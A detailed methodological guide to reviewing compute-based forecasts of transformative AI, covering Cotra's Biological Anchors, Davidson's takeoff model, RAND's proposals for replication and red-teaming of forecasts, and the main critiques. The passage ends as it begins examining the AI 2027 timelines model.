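# How to review compute-based forecasts of transformative AI: replication, sensitivity analysis, model comparison and red-teaming

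## What the models calculate and why outside review is being asked for

A compute-based forecast estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much computation would be enough to train such an AI, projects the growth of computing power and of the methods that use it, and finds the year when the projections meet that requirement. The usual target is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A handful of people built the best-known compute-based models, and the dates these models produce now circulate in industry and government. Reviewing such a model means finding out whether someone else can get the same answer from it, which of its assumptions produce the date, and how the date could be wrong.

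Forecasters chose computation partly because they can count it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives two further reasons in its guide to the most influential of these models. Many modern AI methods are decades old but became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power. Researchers have also found scaling laws, which are regular relations between the computation that goes into an AI model and how well it performs. Neither reason proves that computation is what limits AI progress, and the guide leaves open whether it will still be the main bottleneck in a decade.

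### The core calculation

Raw computation understates progress because better methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation each year. Forecasters call this yearly reduction algorithmic progress. Effective compute is the physical computation in a training run multiplied by the factor by which the computation needed for the same performance has fallen since a base year. It puts large runs with old methods and smaller runs with new ones on a single scale. The compute requirement is the amount of effective compute needed to train transformative AI.

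The numbers are so large that forecasters work in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Let D be the number of OOMs between today's effective compute and the requirement, and g the number of OOMs that effective compute gains in a year. The years to arrival are then

T = D / g

A gap of six OOMs (a factor of a million) closes in twelve years if effective compute grows by half an OOM (a little over threefold) each year.

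The growth rate is itself a sum. Effective compute is the product of the money spent on a training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys and the gain from better methods. Multiplying quantities means adding their orders of magnitude, so

g = g(spending) + g(hardware) + g(algorithms)

Past data give forecasters some basis for estimating all three terms. D is harder to estimate because nobody had trained a transformative AI when the first of these models appeared. Forecasters had no such system whose computation they could count, so they needed a proxy.

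### Biological Anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the computation to train one model whose many running copies would have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used estimates of the computation that went into producing it as a stand-in for the computation needed to train such a model. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, released the work as a draft in four online documents, with code and spreadsheets, and asked readers not to share its key graphs on social media.

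Cotra considered six interpretations of the computation that "went into" a brain. Each gives a biological quantity, called an anchor, for estimating the compute requirement.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation one human brain performs from birth to age 32. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand because AI models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on roughly as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is the computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP a second). Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

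Three anchors in the middle rest on today's neural networks. For these Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the AI performs per second of human-speed experience. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which she put at around 3 × 10¹⁴. K·P^α is the number of data points, with K and α drawn from theory and experiments on how the need for data grows with the number of parameters. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience the AI must go through before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped or hurt. This is about a second for predicting the next word but could be years for learning to run a long project. H multiplies everything else, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split it into short horizons (up to a thousand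 seconds), medium ones (up to a million seconds, or twelve days) and long ones (up to a billion seconds, or 32 years), and made each a separate anchor. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

Cotra then reduced the probability of the lowest compute requirements. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. She reasoned that if that amount or slightly more were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have spent it. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those up to 10²⁷, which removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and barely changed the higher anchors.

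Cotra's weights for the anchors are judgements, and she wrote that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The framework provides no way to estimate how much too low, so she counted that case as no transformative AI this century. This caps the forecast at 90% by 2100, however fast computing grows. She thought assigning 25% to that case was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%.

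That settles the requirement. For the growth of supply Cotra made three separate forecasts, which Epoch AI summarises:

- Algorithmic progress halves the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after a total fall of six OOMs.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy.

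A doubling is 0.30 OOMs. Using the middle of the range for algorithms, we get three rates of about 0.12, 0.12 and 0.15 OOMs a year. These add up to a g of about 0.39 OOMs a year, or growth by a factor of about 2.5 each year. The table shows T = D/g for each anchor, assuming g stays constant and starting from the 10²³ FLOP of 2019.

| Anchor | Central requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Years at 0.39 OOMs a year |
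|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 13 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% | 23 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 26 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 29 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% | 36 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 46 |
| Larger than all anchors | none given | 10% | none this century |

The last column is a simplification. Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude, expected the burst of spending before 2025, and capped later growth, which puts the anchors that require the most compute later than the table shows. For each year, she calculated how much compute a developer could afford. The share of her distribution of compute requirements below that amount is the probability that transformative AI has become affordable by then. This probability was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*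 brought these figures to a wider audience. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, which now looks too late because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she underestimated the growth of effective compute.

She thought the curve overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, because regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could delay it. She also thought it understated the chances later in the century, because by then researchers would probably have found ways to build it other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

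### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's growth rates are set outside the model, so the pace of AI research doesn't change as AI improves. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included that effect in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

His model contains a feedback loop. With more effective compute, developers can train AI that does a larger share of human tasks, including some AI research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments. This adds to the work of human researchers, so methods and chips improve faster. Effective compute then grows faster too, and AI takes over the next share of tasks sooner than it otherwise would have.

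In the formula, g stops being a constant and becomes a quantity that rises as the gap closes. If x is the number of OOMs already covered, each small step dx takes dx/g(x) years, and the total is

T = ∫ dx / g(x), from x = 0 to x = D

With constant growth this is D/g again.

Davidson also changed the model to forecast the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of work to automating all of it. A single requirement gives only one date, so he set one threshold at AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and another at AI that can do 100% of them. The effective-compute gap is the distance between these thresholds, measured in OOMs of effective compute. The loop shortens the time needed to cross it, as some invented figures illustrate. At a steady one OOM a year, a gap of four OOMs takes four years to cross. If growth instead rises evenly across the gap,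 from one OOM a year at the 20% mark to three at the 100% mark, the crossing takes about 2.2 years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, summarises Davidson's finding that, under a wide range of assumptions, only a few years may separate AI that slightly speeds up research from AI that can replace the researchers. The length of this gap depends heavily on how quickly AI can take over research tasks and whether there are some it cannot do. Sarma and colleagues judge these inputs about as uncertain as the estimates of the brain's computation, and think they dominate the model's output. They value the model chiefly because it shows what one has to assume to predict any takeoff. That assessment is fair, but the estimate of "a few years" still depends on inputs that nobody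 has yet measured well.

### A six-week delay, worth two or three days

By late 2026, people were using models of this kind to judge particular decisions. At the end of November, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it. He also announced in the essay that the company had put off training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

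A day later, the AI Futures Project estimated what the six-week delay would achieve. This nonprofit produced the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance has read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that, in the group's modelling, holding back a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this effect.

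The figure is very small because Anthropic's research and development continues during the six-week delay. One training run starts late, but g in the formula is almost unchanged.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve its successors, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. The AI Futures Project estimated that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. It estimated that the 14-day wait, if applied throughout the takeoff, would delay them by two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland said the estimates for the longer wait were highly uncertain and generously assumed that the rule would be in force from January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement.

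Gould and Bostock (2026) promptly ran the project's latest takeoff model themselves for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their runs, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They concluded that Amodei's proposals would not provide the "extra year or two" he had hoped for from pacing.

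The two sets of estimates are reasonably consistent, but they come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is no evidence that the modelling is right. The AI Futures Project has also taken a policy position, calling in July 2026 for superintelligence to be delayed until 2040, and Lifland's post urges a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. None of this makes the estimate of two to three days wrong, but a legislator who wants to rely on it has good reason to ask who outside the group has examined the model in detail.

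### RAND's diagnosis and its four proposals

Neither of the two best-known models, Cotra's and Davidson's, has gone through systematic independent replication or adversarial stress-testing, according to an April 2026 report by Sarma and colleagues. Language models drafted most of that report under human direction and review. Single teams or individuals produce the influential forecasts, and outsiders do not routinely reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions, as they would in other sciences where much depends on a prediction.

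People have examined the parts of these models that interested them, but not systematically. The same report acknowledges thoughtful critiques of Biological Anchors and cites a rerun of such models with newer trend data, which moves the central estimate to around 2030. Sarma and colleagues say the area still lacks competing research groups, models that build on earlier ones, and accumulated knowledge of where the weak points lie. They note that weather forecasting and macroeconomics have had all three for decades.

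*Forecasting Transformative AI: The Biological Anchors Method in a Nutshell*, a sympathetic account published on Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, acknowledges that the method is complex and depends on many assumptions and uncertain estimates, which make it less reliable. Karnofsky still found it the most informative forecast available. A weather model can be checked against the next day's weather, but a forecast of a single unprecedented event has no comparable track record. Reviewers can test the trends used in the forecast against data, but for the rest they have to examine the model's assumptions and calculations.

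The first of four proposals by Sarma and colleagues is to have Biological Anchors and similar models independently replicated and put through sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the forecast date changes when each input changes. They single out willingness to spend, the compute requirement and algorithmic progress as the inputs on which Cotra's result depends. Replication would catch mistakes in the code and gaps in the description, but it would not show that the equations describe the world correctly, because an exact copy of a wrong model produces the same wrong date.

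This is why there is a call for rival models with different structural assumptions, meaning different equations and causal links, not just different numbers. When several forecasts agree, the agreement may reflect something real or a blind spot their makers share. The report points out that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles, so their errors may well be correlated. A model from people with different training, such as econometricians or historians of technology, would help to tell the two cases apart.

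Red-team exercises are the most openly adversarial of the proposals. A red team tries to find out how a forecast could fail, and does not have to produce a better one. Sarma and colleagues want red teams to ask whether the assumptions are reasonable and to construct scenarios in which the predictions fail. They take the idea from intelligence analysis, where similar exercises have proved valuable.

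The remaining proposal is a shared record of the assumptions and parameter values in each leading model, which is needed because existing summaries sometimes misreport them. Cotra gives her short-horizon anchor a weight of 20% and her long-horizon anchor 15%, but Epoch AI's guide swaps the two figures. Sarma and colleagues at one point explain takeoff in Davidson's model as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, although his effective-compute gap ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks. Anyone comparing forecasts from these summaries would be using the wrong weights or definitions. A shared record would also show which difference in assumptions causes two models to disagree.

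The proposals are a short list of priorities for funders and researchers. They don't specify how closely a replication has to match the original, who picks a red team, or how a modeller must respond to critics. The report is a little more definite about institutions. It recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and that the capacity to check their work exist in several places, including universities, governments and civil society. It also acknowledges that if the shortest timelines are right, most of this work would come too late to matter, which is a reason to start with checks that take weeks.

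## Choosing what to review: lessons from the critiques of Biological Anchors

Nobody can check every assumption in a model like Cotra's Biological Anchors in a few weeks, so a reviewer has to choose which ones to check. The reviewer needs to settle which event the model forecasts, what exactly the modeller claims about its date, which parts of the model deserve the most time, and what finding would count against the model. Several able critics examined Biological Anchors closely between 2020 and 2022, but most of them focused on parts of the model other than the one where later data have shown its largest error.

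### Decisions before the work starts

Small differences in the event being forecast can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Cotra forecasts another event, when a developer can afford the computation to train one transformative model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) that it could then take up to four years to build the model and see its economic effect. Comparing Cotra's 2052 with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Scott Alexander did in a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, therefore means comparing different events. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit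 of forecasting evidence, recommends choosing the question first and then a measure that fits it.

A modeller can claim a date, a range or a bound, and different evidence refutes each. Suppose transformative AI became affordable in 2032. A median forecast of 2052 would look poor, and a distribution that put 10% probability on the years before 2031 would look doubtful but not absurd. The claim that transformative AI will probably arrive by 2060 would still stand.

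To decide what to review first, a reviewer can start with the formula T = D/g. A gap of 12 OOMs at Cotra's 0.39 OOMs a year takes 31 years to close. Adding one OOM to the requirement adds 2.6 years, while adding 0.1 OOMs a year to growth removes more than six. The reviewer can also look for inputs that the modeller admits to having researched least. Cotra named four main components of her model and wrote, as Astral Codex Ten quotes, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her estimate rested mainly on one study of image-recognition systems. An input this influential and this little researched belongs at the top of the reviewer's list.

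The last decision is easy to skip. For algorithmic progress, a reviewer in 2020 could have written down that a halving time below 18 months in language models would count against Cotra's estimate of two to three years. Without such a threshold, critics and defenders can both claim that the same later evidence supports their side, as they did in this case.

### Averaging rival anchors

David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and concentrated on how Cotra combined the anchors. She took a weighted average of the probability distributions that each anchor gives for the compute requirement. Roodman objected that the anchors all measure the same quantity. Bayesian statistics combines several uncertain measurements of one quantity by multiplying their probabilities point by point, then rescaling the result to total one. He thought that averaging discards the information that the anchors have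 to agree.

In an invented example, two equally weighted anchors are bell curves centred on 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two OOMs. Their average has two humps, and at 10³⁵ the curve is only about 9% as high as at either peak. Multiplying them gives a single hump at 10³⁵ with a standard deviation of 1.4 OOMs, so the forecaster is most confident in a value that neither anchor favours. Roodman acknowledged that this looks odd, and explained it as the least unlikely value if both measurements carry information. Multiplying also gives narrower curves more influence. If the lower anchor had a standard deviation of one OOM, the combined peak would move to 10³².

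A third possibility is that either route to transformative AI would be enough. Developers will then take whichever they can afford first, so the requirement is the lower of the two. The table shows the results of all three rules for the original pair of anchors, assuming independent errors and growth of 0.39 OOMs a year from 10²³ FLOP in 2019.

| Rule | When it applies | Median year | Chance by 2040 |
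|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Exactly one anchor is right | 2050 | 36% |
| Multiply | Both measure the same quantity | 2050 | 0.4% |
| Take the lower | Either route would be enough | 2037 | 72% |

Averaging and multiplying give the same median, but the chance of an early arrival differs by a factor of about ninety, which a reviewer who checked only the headline date would miss.

Cotra's neural-network anchors are competing hypotheses about what the first affordable transformative AI will be like. That system cannot need both a short horizon and a long one, so multiplying those two distributions makes no sense, and averaging them is better. Including the evolution anchor in the average is harder to defend, because Cotra treated it as a soft upper limit on what developers would need, which is closer to the third rule.

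Roodman also opposed mechanical multiplication and wanted forecasters to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks. He proposed a single framework with two levels. The inner level is a training run, which corresponds to learning over a lifetime. The outer level is the search for a good design, which researchers carry out in AI and evolution carried out in animals, and each step of that search requires a whole training run. Cotra kept the average. She released the draft that September after an internal review, according to her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022).

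### Are brains any guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the anchors altogether. He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as a dialogue between himself and earlier forecasters, in which an imagined Open Philanthropy speaks for Cotra's report.

His main argument is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. We know enough about food and electricity to see that this comparison is silly. In his view, comparing computation looks better only because we don't know how either a brain or a future AGI uses it.

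Yudkowsky's precedent was a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky concluded that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on three things, of which Moravec could extrapolate only the first: the available hardware, what researchers know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge.

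Yudkowsky expected somebody to find a method that needed less computation than the one Cotra described, because knowledge mostly accumulates. He therefore argued that her compute requirement was predictably too high and her date too late. His imagined Open Philanthropy replied that the model already included algorithmic progress. To test that reply, he calculated that Cotra's rate implied methods had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, the methods of 2006 with 50 times the computation could repeat any AI achievement of 2021, which he thought plainly false.

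This is a good test, but Yudkowsky's dialogue leaves it unanswered, because he writes that he cannot predict how Open Philanthropy would explain its model's fit to the past. Readers did offer answers, which Astral Codex Ten collected in 2022. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, used the example of chess programs. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. But the old algorithms could not have reached the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware. The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on whether one asks how much computation an old level of performance requires today, or how much the old methods would have needed to reach a new level. Cotra's source had measured the first, but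 forecasting a system nobody has built yet depends more on the second.

Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disputes the comparison with power consumption. He argues that computation is a relevant basis for forecasts because AI performance improves systematically with it and because AI systems were approaching the brain's scale just as they began to succeed at tasks such as vision. He also thinks human researchers can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. One reader objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since Yudkowsky denies that evolution's search and human research are similar enough for one to inform the other.

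Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median fitted the rule, and he hinted that adjustable inputs had helped. When Matthew Barnett ran a regression on past forecasts, the trend did not match the law well, though it came closer once he left out every date after 2100. A more useful version of the suspicion, raised in 2026, was that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep a respectable date. In her defence, hardly any research on that rate existed in 2020, so she had few estimates to choose from. But when she shortened her forecast in 2022, she found several other inputs to revise. A reviewer with access to dated drafts could check whether inputs changed after the modeller saw the result.

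In a prize-winning external review in 2022, Jennifer Lin questioned another premise, that scaling up the methods of 2020 far enough would produce transformative AI. Cotra's report mentions a theorem that a large enough neural network can represent practically any function. Lin replied that training may not find such a network. For example, a simple feedforward network, in which information passes once from input to output, can in principle do addition, but if it is trained only on sums of up to a certain number of digits, it fails on longer ones.

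Readers pointed out that this result doesn't cover the more elaborate networks behind modern language models. Lin agreed, and described the argument as an example of how someone might show limits for those networks too. The argument removes one reason to expect scaling to work, but doesn't give a reason to expect it to fail.

### A bound or a date

Karnofsky's broader defence is that critics tested the wrong claim, because he thinks Biological Anchors bounds the date of transformative AI rather than pinpointing it. If the brute-force route that Cotra describes would work, then once a developer can afford it, somebody will probably build transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one. A new paradigm would bring the date forward without invalidating the bound. Karnofsky quotes passages in which Cotra makes the same argument.

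Informed by the model, he judged that transformative AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and about a two in three chance by 2100. He would be mildly surprised if it had not arrived by 2060, which he would normally translate into 60–65%, but he lowered the figure because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. A reviewer should record such an adjustment separately, because examining the model's code would not reveal it.

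The defence answers much of Yudkowsky's attack on the assumed method but leaves two difficulties. One is that a bound holds only if the brute-force route works. Karnofsky agreed that computation is not the only obstacle, since researchers also need data, experiments and a way to give the AI a huge number of attempts at the task. Even the evolution anchor is not a strict ceiling, because it counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' world, which Cotra thought likely, but not certain, to take less computation than simulating the animals. Yudkowsky doubted that the assumed architecture would work at all, while Karnofsky thought something close to it probably would. Karnofsky accepted that people could disagree about this, but pointed out that most of Yudkowsky's piece was about other things.

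The other difficulty is that Cotra did not present her output only as a bound. She weighed the distortions in both directions and decided to read her probabilities as "a rough central estimate". Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but he also had little sympathy for anyone who put it above 50%. That upper bound implies that early arrival is unlikely, a claim directly threatened by any method that needs less compute.

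*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares Karnofsky's summary of Biological Anchors (more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055) with the reviewers' own reading (18% by 2036 and 50% by 2050). Cotra gives roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The differences are modest. This check takes an afternoon, but it doesn't test whether the underlying figures are right.

### The growth rates

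The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's calculation added little to its assumption about Moore's law, the continuing fall in the price of computing. If hardware keeps getting cheaper for long enough, someone will be able to afford even the computation needed to rerun evolution. When nostalgebraist changed only the hardware forecast, Cotra's 78% probability of transformative AI by 2100 fell to 52% with roughly three orders of magnitude of hardware improvement and to 34% with none.

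Defenders replied that a model with such a wide range of requirements should behave this way. Hardware improvement of several orders of magnitude is a very large change, and removing it barely affects the chances over the next ten or twenty years. They also had to correct a later critic, who took the 34% to be the result of a 144-fold improvement when it was the result of no improvement at all. On that reading, a further sixfold gain appeared to add 18 percentage points, and the critic called the output nonsense. The critic then corrected the error, which rerunning the calculation would have exposed immediately.

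nostalgebraist also warned, in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research. Few people followed this up. In 2022 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Open Philanthropy would probably say the model was not very sensitive to that input, and his own experiment seemed to support this. He changed the weights on the anchors, reduced the maximum spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes did not do much. But he made them all at once, so their effects partly cancelled out: faster algorithms pulled the date forward, while lower spending and slower hardware progress pushed it back.

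Hobbhahn came closest to identifying the main error. He argued that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low, partly because it was based on image-recognition systems, which were improving more slowly than language models, and partly because it left out better software for running chips and the help that AI already gives researchers. He adapted her code and assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also assumed that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's computation per second, rather than ten times the brain's, as Cotra had assumed, and cut the weights on the genome and evolution anchors from 10% each to 1% and 3%. Together, these changes moved the median forecast from 2052 to 2036.

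Hobbhahn also changed several inputs at once, so the 16 years cannot be attributed to any one of them. His other criticism was that the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered the halving times for hardware and algorithms as single fixed values, although they are uncertain and may change. He tried to limit his bias by listing his disagreements before checking how they affected the date. One of them made the date later, because he expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did. He withdrew this disagreement in 2023, when newer data accounted for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use.

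### The critics' record by 2026

In his retrospective, Alexander says Cotra forecast spending and hardware prices almost correctly. He blames the late arrival date mostly on her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year against a later estimate of about 200%. Those trends come from data, but Alexander judges 2052 too late mainly by comparing it with newer forecasts, which is weaker evidence.

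He dismisses most of the argument over anchors as unimportant. He reports that the extreme ones cancel out, and that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. A published reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and generous aliens at the other. The two might cancel out, but anyone who saw them would distrust the middle of the forecast too. The reply has the stronger argument, because cancellation only keeps the median stable. As the two-anchor example shows, distributions with the same median can give very different chances of an early date. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

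Alexander is right that the anchors matter less than they seemed to, but the reason is faster growth. At 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, two anchors three OOMs apart give dates nearly eight years apart. At about one OOM a year, close to the rate he reports for recent years, the dates are three years apart.

Alexander concluded that the short-horizon anchor, which is based on seconds, was ruled out, but he confused two measures. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. Early in 2026 this was in the range of hours. Cotra's horizon length describes the training, not the tasks that a finished AI completes. Much of the training of these systems consists of predicting the next word, which has a horizon of about a second. If that training produces AI that handles tasks lasting hours, it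 is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, although developers now add training on longer tasks, which makes the evidence less clear.

The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's paradigm shift has happened. Alexander acknowledges a jump around 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but thinks it was too small to count. The reply does count it. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about one OOM more training computation than GPT-4, while earlier generations had gained two, so much of the progress must have come from somewhere else. Others answered that longer computation soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can go. Yudkowsky never said how large a change would qualify, so nobody can settle this from the data. He was right that the date would move earlier, but his forecast can't be scored more precisely because he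 declined to give a distribution.

| Critic | Main target | Caught | Missed or left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Averaging the anchors | The anchors contradict each other and the average hides it | Multiplying them would have made early dates look even less likely |
| Yudkowsky | Biological comparisons and fixed methods | The forecast was too late | No replacement for deep learning so far; the two sides dispute whether longer computation counts as a shift |
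| nostalgebraist | Dependence on Moore's law | One or two inputs could decide the result; algorithmic progress had thin support | Hardware was not where the forecast went wrong |
| Lin | Whether the methods of 2020 scale | A network's ability to represent a solution does not show that training finds it | Scaling has mostly continued; the technical argument covers only simple networks |
| Hobbhahn | Growth rates and several anchors | Algorithmic progress was too slow and its uncertainty missing | Wrong about hardware; by late 2023 he thought his own median too late |

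The table relies on hindsight, so it gives the critics more credit than a reader in 2022 could have. Nothing at the time indicated that nostalgebraist's aside, or one item on Hobbhahn's long list, would be the objection that mattered most.

### What "systematic" would add

The statement by Sarma and colleagues that the model has had no systematic replication is fair, but largely because of the word "systematic", since outsiders did rerun the model. Hobbhahn modified Cotra's code, Alexander used her spreadsheet, and nostalgebraist tried other hardware forecasts. None of them rebuilt the model from its description, so each would have inherited any mistake in the original. Hobbhahn also warned that he might have introduced mistakes of his own when he changed the code.

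The critics also chose their targets independently, by interest and expertise. Three of the five focused on the anchors or on whether the assumed methods would work. A systematic review would first list every input and structural assumption, then record how well the modeller had researched each one, how much it affects the forecast date, and who had checked it. In 2020, such a list would have shown that algorithmic progress had one main source, a large effect on the date, and no one assigned to check it.

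It would also separate different kinds of disagreement. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. Hobbhahn disputes the halving times, a factual question that new measurements can settle. Roodman disagrees about how to combine hypotheses, and measuring hardware or algorithms won't help resolve that. Yudkowsky's critique mixes the two kinds, so a reviewer would have to separate his testable claim about old methods from his general distrust of biological comparisons before asking the modeller to answer either.

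Finally, a systematic review would be repeated. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing predictions with outcomes as evidence accumulates. Hobbhahn published an objection to the algorithmic progress input in 2022, along with a replacement value, and anyone who had rechecked that input each year could have seen the median change.

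## Reproducing a model from its code and its description

Reproduction means getting a published result again by running the original code with the original inputs. The critics who reran Biological Anchors started this way. Replication means rebuilding the model independently from its description and comparing the results. A reviewer needs both, because the model described in a forecast's text can differ from the one in its code. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal found several such differences in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*.

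| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the version of the text, code and inputs | Later changes that look like errors | Whether any version is right |
| 2. Run the authors' code | Missing inputs; results nobody can obtain again | Bugs, which simply run again |
| 3. Compare every published figure with the output | Graphs and tables that came from somewhere else | Errors that the figures share with the code |
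| 4. Rebuild the model from the text alone | Undocumented choices; code that departs from the text | Errors in the description itself |
| 5. Explain every mismatch | Whether the cause is a bug, an omission or a judgement | Whether the judgement is sound |
| 6. Run the model backwards | Equations that contradict the past | Which of the equations that fit the past will hold |

### The AI 2027 timelines model

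*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. A superhuman coder is an AI agent that finishes coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. This definition covers the coding involved in AI research but not the choice of what to research, so it is much narrower than transformative AI.

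The model has a gap and a rate, like the formula T = D/g, but it measures the gap in doublings of the time horizon. It uses the horizon at an 80% success rate, rather than the 50% METR usually reports. At 80%, the best system in March 2025 had a horizon of 15 minutes.

The first method, time-horizon extension, projects the 15-minute horizon forward until it reaches the length required for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that length at 1.5 months of human work. Lifland put it at ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Both started with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling and 10% to one that grows by 10%. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. The method then adds about four months for making the AI cheap and fast enough,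 and subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release. It then shortens the whole timeline because AI increasingly helps with AI research.

The second method, benchmarks and gaps, starts later, when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It estimates how long AI will then take to reach a time horizon of about half a month of work, and adds the time needed to overcome further obstacles, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for the time horizon and 24.5 months for the further obstacles, at the 2024 pace of progress. He preferred this method because it models those obstacles explicitly.

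A program of about 300 lines runs both methods. It draws each uncertain input from a range, calculates a date and repeats this thousands of times. Lifland's median was August 2027 with the first method and December 2028 with the second.

### Fixing the version and running the code

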